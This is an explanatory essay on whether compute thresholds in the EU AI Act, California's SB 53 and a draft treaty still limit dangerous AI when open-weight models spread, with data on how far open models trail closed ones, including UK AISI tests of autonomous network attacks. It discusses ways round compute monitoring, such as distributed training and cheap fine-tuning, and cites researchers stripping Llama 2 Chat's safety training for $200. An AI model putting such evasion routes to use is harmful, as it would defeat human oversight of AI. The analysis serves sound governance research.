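# Whether frontier-scale compute still limits dangerous AI when weaker models are openly released

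## Open models, training compute and the rules that measure it

An open-weight AI model has parameters (the numbers set during training) that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Governments have begun to regulate the largest models of both kinds, mostly based on how much computation was used to train them.

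People disagree about which models should be openly released. Some proposals would let anyone download narrow or weaker models while general-purpose models stay closed. Critics say general capability will spread through the open models anyway. Defenders reply that this matters little, because dangerous general capability still takes very large training runs, which need data centres full of specialised chips that a government can find and monitor. Their argument depends on how developers train models and how regulators count the computation.

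### How developers train a language model, and what a download allows

A language model is a very large set of parameters, also called weights, arranged in a fixed structure that predicts what comes next in a text. Text is split into tokens, each a word or part of one. Training starts with nearly random parameters. The computer compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over trillions of tokens. This long first phase is called pretraining. The pretrained model has learned a great deal about language, facts and computer code, but it is awkward to use because it only continues the text it is given.

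Post-training turns the pretrained model into a product. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training in much the same way on a far smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rates the attempts (for mathematics or code, this can be an automatic check), and the update makes the better attempts more likely. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) say that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can increase a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The 1% figure dates from early 2024, before developers started selling "reasoning" models trained with long runs of reinforcement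 learning, so it is probably too low for many current models.

Someone who downloads the weights gets the product of all this work without paying for it. They can run the model on their own or rented chips, without anyone's permission and out of the developer's sight. They can fine-tune it for a new purpose or to stop it refusing harmful requests. The developer can't take it back. The download doesn't include the chips needed to train the next, stronger model, and it usually doesn't include the training data either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft treaty that would halt most large-scale training. Scher and colleagues concede that no one can feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. They think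 it feasible to stop only large modifications.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform a total of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

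For a language model there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the idle ones add no compute.

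Take DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues give the same figure, rounded to 3 × 10^24. They estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 would have taken more than six years, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

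The formula covers one training run. It leaves out failed runs, small experiments, the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. Two people can therefore honestly report different totals for the same model, so a rule based on compute has to specify which of these items count.

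### Why regulators chose compute

A regulator would rather sort models by what they can do. But as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it, and by then someone may have stolen the weights. If the developer has released the weights openly, anyone can download them. Training compute can be estimated much earlier, because the developer chooses N and D before the run begins. The developer also has a strong commercial reason to get the estimate right, since it is about to pay for the chips.

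Training compute is also hard to manipulate. Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given training method, a developer can stay under a compute limit only by accepting a weaker model, whereas a developer might stay under a limit on test scores by deliberately scoring badly. Compute also roughly tracks the cost of training. At a 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, they estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. A threshold in that range doesn't affect universities or most start-ups.

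Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer uses. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and it can report this without looking at the customer's data or code. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sums up the case with three properties of compute: it is detectable, since large runs need buildings and a lot of power; excludable, since states can restrict the sale of chips; and quantifiable. But so far, outside checks are mostly a possibility. Ansari found that the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

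Few advocates of these thresholds claim that compute measures danger well. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says they are appealing because they easily identify models of possible concern in advance, "albeit imperfectly". Heim and Koessler would use them only as a first filter, then test the model itself to decide what precautions it needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that advised California's governor, calls thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools" and says lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as the cutoff.

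### What each threshold triggers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its hardware secure. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, so the compute threshold is a proxy for the capabilities that create systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose models also have more basic duties, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says those duties apply from August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine applies from August 2026.

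In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit assessment. The duties on general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, kept their original dates, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer above that threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also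 publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

Under SB 53, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts. The developer may release the model once it has filed the required paperwork. In its findings, the legislature said that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, favoring ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

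No federal counterpart is in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the House of Representatives, uses the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes, so SB 53 remained in force at the end of November 2026.

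The European and Californian thresholds trigger paperwork, testing and security requirements, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code and give supervised access to its data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. The treaty would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3's training run, which used a third of the compute needed to reach the European threshold and a thirtieth of that needed to reach the Californian one.

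No one knows what the right compute threshold is, as the disagreement among other treaty proposals shows. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP from four sets of authors, with the highest ten thousand times the lowest.

The rules also differ on which computation counts, and for open models this may matter as much as the threshold. A recital of the EU Act counts all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because otherwise every fine-tuned version of a model would need its own measurement. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower cap of 10^23 for post-training, and treat any further training of a model that predates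 the treaty as post-training. These rules and proposals do not fully settle who is responsible when one party pretrains a model and another modifies it. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so on a natural reading, someone who downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it with little compute would not qualify.

### The tiered regime and the models it has to sort

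A tiered regime would divide models into those that anyone may download and those that must stay on the developer's servers. Neither the EU's duties nor California's do this. In the simplest form, developers may publish the weights of narrow models but must offer general-purpose models only as a hosted service, where they can watch for misuse, refuse customers and shut a model down. A looser form also lets them publish general-purpose models below some level of compute or tested ability. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has a related provision, though it covers training rather than release. An international technical body could grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe, in some cases even above 10^24 FLOP.

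Any such regime needs a test of what makes a model general. SB 53 already contains one in its definition of a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks.

Some models plainly fail. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes the sequence of a protein and predicts its three-dimensional shape. OpenAI's Whisper turns recorded speech into text. These are narrow models, and no clever prompt will get either of them to plan a cyberattack. (Narrow does not mean harmless. Heim and Koessler allow that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they leave part of that problem to other kinds of regulation.)

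Suppose a developer trains a small general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, training takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. The model can run on a good laptop, and it can chat, translate, summarise and write simple programs, though less well than a large model. It meets every part of California's definition of a foundation model and is exempt from the duties only because of its size.

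General models specialised for one job are the hardest case. Meta made Code Llama in 2023 by continuing to train Llama 2, a general language model, on computer code. Code Llama is a coding tool by purpose but a general model by training history, and the extra training need not erase Llama 2's general ability. If the open tier admits models by their stated purpose, it will include Code Llama and much of that general ability. Judging models by training history would exclude Code Llama, but also many useful and fairly harmless tools.

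A limit on compute does little to prevent this kind of specialisation. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP. That cap would still allow about 450 billion tokens of further training on DeepSeek-V3, by the 6ND estimate, and the first 45 billion would need no one's approval. For comparison, Meta made most versions of Code Llama by training Llama 2 on about 500 billion more tokens.

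## The argument that compute still limits dangerous AI, premise by premise

A defender of the tiered regime can admit that a model like Code Llama makes general ability available in the open tier and still hold that compute is the "binding constraint" on dangerous AI. The phrase comes from economics and means something narrower than "important".

### What makes a constraint binding

An input is a binding constraint on a result if more of that input would change the result and more of the other inputs would not.

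Suppose a small company is using reinforcement learning to teach a model to program. It has enough chip time for 10^24 FLOP of training and 200,000 practice problems with automatic checks. The model learns all it can from each problem in about 10^18 FLOP, so the company can make good use of only 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what it has. Doubling the chip time would not improve the model, but doubling the number of problems would let the company usefully train for twice as long. The binding constraint is therefore the number of problems, even though training also requires compute.

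A government could take away half of this company's chips without slowing it down, but if it took nine-tenths, the company could work through only 100,000 problems, and compute would become the limit. What limits the company therefore depends on how much of each resource it has, and a regulator can make compute the limit by removing enough of it.

In practice, a developer can partly make up for poor methods with more chips, or for fewer chips with better methods, so several inputs can each partly limit progress at the same time. The claim that compute limits trailing developers then means that extra compute would close more of their gap with the leaders than better data, methods or staff would.

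Compute can limit what a developer builds without being sufficient to build it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a simple model in which a developer's spending on compute determines how well its AI performs. But they warn that access to a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a powerful AI model, because large training runs are difficult engineering projects that require talented researchers. A company that gets the chips it needs may still be limited by a shortage of engineers.

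People also wrongly infer that compute is the binding constraint because it is easy to observe. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rate compute, data, algorithms and talent on the three properties that Ansari lists, and on how concentrated their supply is. Only compute rates high on all four properties. That is a good reason to regulate through compute, but the ratings describe what governments can control, not what developers are short of. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that compute is important.

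### The four premises

The defender's argument needs compute to bind, and it needs three other things to be true as well:

1. Compute is what keeps trailing developers behind.
2. Neither the outputs of closed models nor downloadable weights replace most of that compute.
3. Dangerous general capability stays above what smaller training runs can reach.
4. Governments can see the large runs, and developers keep the resulting weights from release.

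Suppose trailing developers have enough chips but lack know-how. They could then catch up without more chips by using a published training recipe or hiring an engineer from a leading developer. An open release with a detailed technical report might also supply that know-how. A government could still stop them by taking away their chips, since compute would still be necessary, but it could no longer call openly released models harmless on the grounds that they give nobody any compute.

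Even if compute does hold them back, they may be able to get its benefit without doing the training, because weights are in effect stored compute. Pilz and colleagues first assume that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. They then drop this assumption, partly because a leading developer that publishes its parameters lets everyone else past the compute barrier. Training on a closed model's answers may have a similar effect. How much compute the open tier replaces depends on which models are in it. AlphaFold's weights would be almost no help to someone building a general model. Code Llama's would save them nearly all the compute needed to train a model like Llama 2, though that is a small part of what a much stronger model would need.

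The third premise can fail even if trailing developers never catch up, because a model can be well behind the best and still be good enough to help someone make a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The "access effect" lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" raises the performance a given budget can buy, so the biggest spenders also move ahead. Together, these effects imply that large spenders reach a dangerous capability first and others reach it later.

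Compute limits access to the most capable model for as long as more compute keeps producing better models, but it limits access to a particular dangerous capability only until that capability takes little compute to reach. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers' stronger models might protect people in the meantime, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

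If the fourth premise fails, the other three don't help much. Trailing developers may be unable to train a dangerous model, but someone with enough chips could train one in secret, or train one openly and publish it.

### Two conditions for a training ban

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a shorter list of premises. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could lose the ability to halt AI development. He takes the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues as his example of a halt, and says its compute threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips to train and models that developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous.

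Distributed training, which splits one run across many small sites, would undermine the condition about clusters. Better algorithms would undermine both conditions. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A government could respond by lowering the threshold, but eventually a dangerous run would fit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

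Barnett's condition about models below the threshold applies the third premise to a particular number, and his condition about clusters is part of the fourth premise. He has no counterpart to the first premise and doesn't need one, because a ban on large training runs works if dangerous AI requires such runs, whether or not the developers it stops were short of chips.

The second premise is part of Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous", which covers systems that can directly cause catastrophic harm, systems that can substantially help to develop such systems, and any system that someone could modify to do either. If a trailing developer could cheaply upgrade a small open model into a dangerous one, the small model is therefore already dangerous, and the threshold has failed. This makes the condition much harder to meet than it sounds, because a regulator would have to predict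 what people will manage to do with the weights for years after release. Barnett says that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous development.

The treaty would stop large runs everywhere, so closed models would stop getting much better, but under the tiered regime they would keep improving on the developers' servers. Customers could collect their outputs, and thieves could try to steal their weights, which, as Barnett points out, need only a few chips to run. The tiered regime therefore depends more than the treaty does on the second premise and on the developers' security.

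### Who makes the argument

Most support for the premises comes from researchers who study compute governance and tend to be cautious about open release. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, give the fullest version of the argument. They report that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, either had a lot of compute or had received large grants from someone who did. This is decent evidence for the first premise, but organisations with many chips usually also have more money and better engineers, so it doesn't show which of these the slower groups lacked.

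They also acknowledge limits to compute governance, which they think works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They think long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. They come closest to endorsing an open tier when they discuss a hypothetical international laboratory, which might publish a model's weights once the risks look low enough, perhaps after stronger models have overtaken it.

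Pilz and colleagues likewise conclude that overseeing large compute users helps with the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Belfield is more confident. He describes a possible frontier run in 2030 that would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4, and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He says no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much. But that is the cost of staying at the frontier, and a dangerous model might cost far less. Belfield also says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced.

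*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the more modest claim that frontier AI's dependence on a very specific chip supply chain gives governments significant leverage. The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further towards a tiered regime in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that favours AI tools over autonomous general systems. He calls hardware a core tool of governance because it does not cross borders as easily as software. He would also impose special liability rules on AI developers, but exempt systems that are weak, narrow, or trained and run on less than a tenth of his proposed compute cap. A weak general model could qualify, so his exemptions resemble the looser form of the tiered regime, though they concern liability rather than the release of weights.

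Defenders of open models often make arguments that don't depend on compute. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, and recommends openness by default even at the frontier. Following that recommendation would make the fourth premise false. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models, emphasises defence. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. This could be true even if compute limited nobody. To conclude from the compute researchers' premises that open release is safe, a defender has to add a step that most of those researchers don't take.

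### Who rejects it

The most direct attack on the role of compute comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that large spenders will eventually get so little from extra compute that small ones will nearly catch up. They start from a published formula for how a language model improves with training:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and C is its effective compute. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the part of the loss above 1.7 by about 30%.

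Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000 on a model. The small developer keeps its spending at $1,000, but cheaper chips and better algorithms multiply its effective compute by about 3.9 a year. The large developer gets the same help and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year. The gap between their losses grows at first, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because both losses are approaching the same floor. After ten years the large developer is using over 300,000 times as much compute as the small one, but by the formula the gap is less than half its peak. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to keep frontier capability from becoming ubiquitous.

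There are good reasons to doubt that this happens so smoothly. In the calculation, the small developer gets every improvement in algorithms as soon as the large one does, but Pilz and colleagues observe that leading companies have become reluctant to publish their methods. A small difference in loss can also hide a large difference in ability. As Gundlach and colleagues note, very little text involves elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that text well. They are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that human text does not. In their own data, the gap to the best model on a knowledge test narrowed markedly among models with similar prices, but seemed to stay constant or grow among models of similar size. The paper seriously challenges the idea that compute will separate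 developers forever, but it is weak evidence that compute has already stopped separating them.

Other critics accept that dangerous capabilities will first appear in expensive models but deny that they will stay there. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, models actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more actors find it worth acquiring, and their number increasingly exceeds the number the regime would allow to have it.

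In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, concludes from the same pattern that governments should use "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's interview with her, *Helen Toner*, explains a buffer as the time between the first, usually costly, demonstration of a capability and its wide availability at low cost. On this account, compute delays the spread of a dangerous capability, which is useful if people spend the delay preparing but falls far short of making openly released models permanently safe.

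Enforcement is a separate worry. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that nuclear nonproliferation had enormous costs but was at least somewhat enforceable, because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The essay warns against similar controls on AI. Sastry and colleagues use the comparison in favor of controls, with chips in the role of uranium. The analogy holds better for training a model than for running one, because a finished model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied by anyone.

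Some critics focus on what happens after release. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post about open models, objects that nearly all the defences proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assume that bad actors don't have the weights. In the Next Web article, Henry Papadatos replies to Delangue that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

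### Today's open tier is not the proposed one

Nearly all the evidence about these premises comes from a world where anyone can download a strong general model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how, in early 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek each announced models that were very good at writing software, and DeepSeek published its model's weights. Within months OpenAI and Anthropic had released much better closed models, but an update to DeepSeek's open R1 model soon brought it close to them again. The strict form of the tiered regime would have prohibited the release of R1's weights.

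Today the lag is the time until an open-weight model matches a closed one, and estimates run from months to nearly two years. If a rule barred developers from publishing general models, no open-weight model could legally match the closed ones. The lag would then be the time until a developer whom the rule doesn't reach, or who ignores it, privately trains a comparable model.

That could well take longer than the current lag. Trailing developers can now build on one another's weights, use open models to write training data, and study the technical reports released with them. Without new open models, they would have to do more of this work themselves, and compute might limit them more than it does today. It is hard to say how much longer they would take. General models already downloaded would remain in use, and a rule in one country would not stop companies in another from publishing new ones.

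Measured lags also mostly describe well-funded companies such as DeepSeek and Meta, which train on thousands of chips and choose to publish the results. They don't measure how quickly a small group could build a dangerous model from whatever was still available under the proposed regime. Experiments that measure how much compute a particular shortcut saves, such as starting from existing weights, are better evidence of that speed, provided people could still get the model the shortcut starts from.

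## How far open models trail closed ones

Measurements published in 2026 put the best open-weight models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates vary partly because open models are closer behind at some tasks than at others, but much of the variation comes from how people measure the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model of spring 2026, was about two months behind on the tests its developer chose to report and about eight months behind on the US government's tests.

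### Months behind and points behind

On a chart of capability scores over time, the best closed models form a staircase that steps up with each new record, and the best open models form a second, lower one. The horizontal distance between the two is the lag in months, and the vertical distance on any date is the gap in points.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. A closed model first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its release day. It was also 6.1 points behind the best closed model that day, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which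 scores 157.7.

Both gaps change over time. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the vertical gap to 7.8 points. The horizontal gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and by the end of May Kimi K2.6 was more than six months behind. An open model's measured lag is therefore smallest on the day it comes out.

A government or a hospital would want to know how long it will be before anyone can download a model as good as today's best closed one. Looking back from an open model also doesn't quite answer that. For GPT-5, the wait was more than eight months. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 was the first open model in Epoch's table to score higher. (GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had come within 0.06 points two weeks earlier.) On the day when open models were "five months behind", people had already waited eight months for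 an open model as good as GPT-5. Nobody could know in April how long the wait for an open match to GPT-5.5 Pro would be. A past lag predicts that wait only if open and closed models both keep improving at the same pace.

### Why eight points came out as four months

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score that both groups had reached, it measured how much later open models reached it, then averaged the delays. The best open model's score was on average 7 points below the best closed model's at the same time, with an interval of 0 to 14.

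For its May 2026 update, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average vertical gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. Epoch describes the gap as slightly larger than in October, but four months is well inside the October interval and the two averages come from different procedures, so I would not read a trend into them.

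The two figures for May, 8 points and four months, also seem inconsistent. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. Epoch's comparison of the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also suggests a lag of more than four months, since OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch defines "significantly". Epoch randomly redraws its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in as few as 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The remaining difference, between six months and nearly seven, is small enough to be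 explained by rounding and the uneven size of the steps.

The rule is reasonable for testing whether an open model has plausibly caught up, but it resolves every uncertainty in open models' favour, so noisier scores would make the lag look even shorter. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 146.5, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, scores 147.3. By central scores, V3.2 was seven and a half months behind, because closed models had passed its level when o3 came out. If V3.2 counts as level with o3, the lag is measured from GPT-5's release in August and falls to under four months. The two scores differ by less than a point, while Epoch's interval for V3.2 alone is nine points wide. For general ability, six months is the better reading of Epoch's data.

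### Short hacking tasks and long attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the lag for one dangerous ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, the lag is four months on short tasks and seven months on long ones.

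The 70 short tasks include reverse engineering, cryptography and breaking into web applications. The easiest are suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, at every level of difficulty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts GLM-5.2's lag at 4.3 months. AISI matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark places DeepSeek V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and the earlier GPT-5, so its lag could be anywhere from 5 to 8.5 months.

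For the long tasks, AISI builds simulated networks and lets the model attack them autonomously. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this test, which is outside the headline range.

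AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Someone worried about misuse might still give these results more weight, since breaking into a real organisation usually takes many steps.

AISI also says the gap has narrowed. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 found lags of six to ten months. But the newer range is based on two models, and AISI tested one of them, GLM-5.2, within weeks of its release, when its lag was near its smallest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an earlier range of four to eight months, but it used other organisations' data, so that range doesn't show whether the lag in AISI's own tests has changed.

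These comparisons give every model the same number of tokens. An attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money, and open models are cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. The extra attempts would shorten the effective lag on tasks where the model fails by chance, but wouldn't help much where every run stalls at the same step.

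Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon overtook GLM-5.2. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, found K3 well below the most recent closed models at cyber tasks. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says this fits the lag of four to seven months that AISI found earlier. That may be right, but the step counts don't establish it, because later steps are harder than earlier ones and converting 17 steps into months would require knowing when a closed model first averaged 17.

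### Public tests and private ones

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro makes the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and found V4 Pro closer in capability to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

CAISI uses a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

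P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, give or take 28, and GPT-5.5 scores 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. An eight-month gap is therefore large, even though it can sound like near parity.

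The disagreement with DeepSeek comes from a few tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Repairing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
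| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro keeps up with Opus 4.6 on the public science and mathematics tests but falls 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests whose questions developers can't easily see. One would expect this pattern if developers of open models tune them towards the public benchmarks. Epoch says its own estimate of the lag may be too short for the same reason, since public results make up much of the index. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not select them to make V4 Pro look bad.

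Tuning is probably only part of the explanation. V4 Pro trails by 14 points on the hacking challenges, which are also public. All the strong current models score above 90% on the mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Some of the gap on private tests may appear because those tests are harder and involve longer work. Either way, a lag estimated mostly from familiar public tests will tend to be too short.

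The same problem came up in July, when CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

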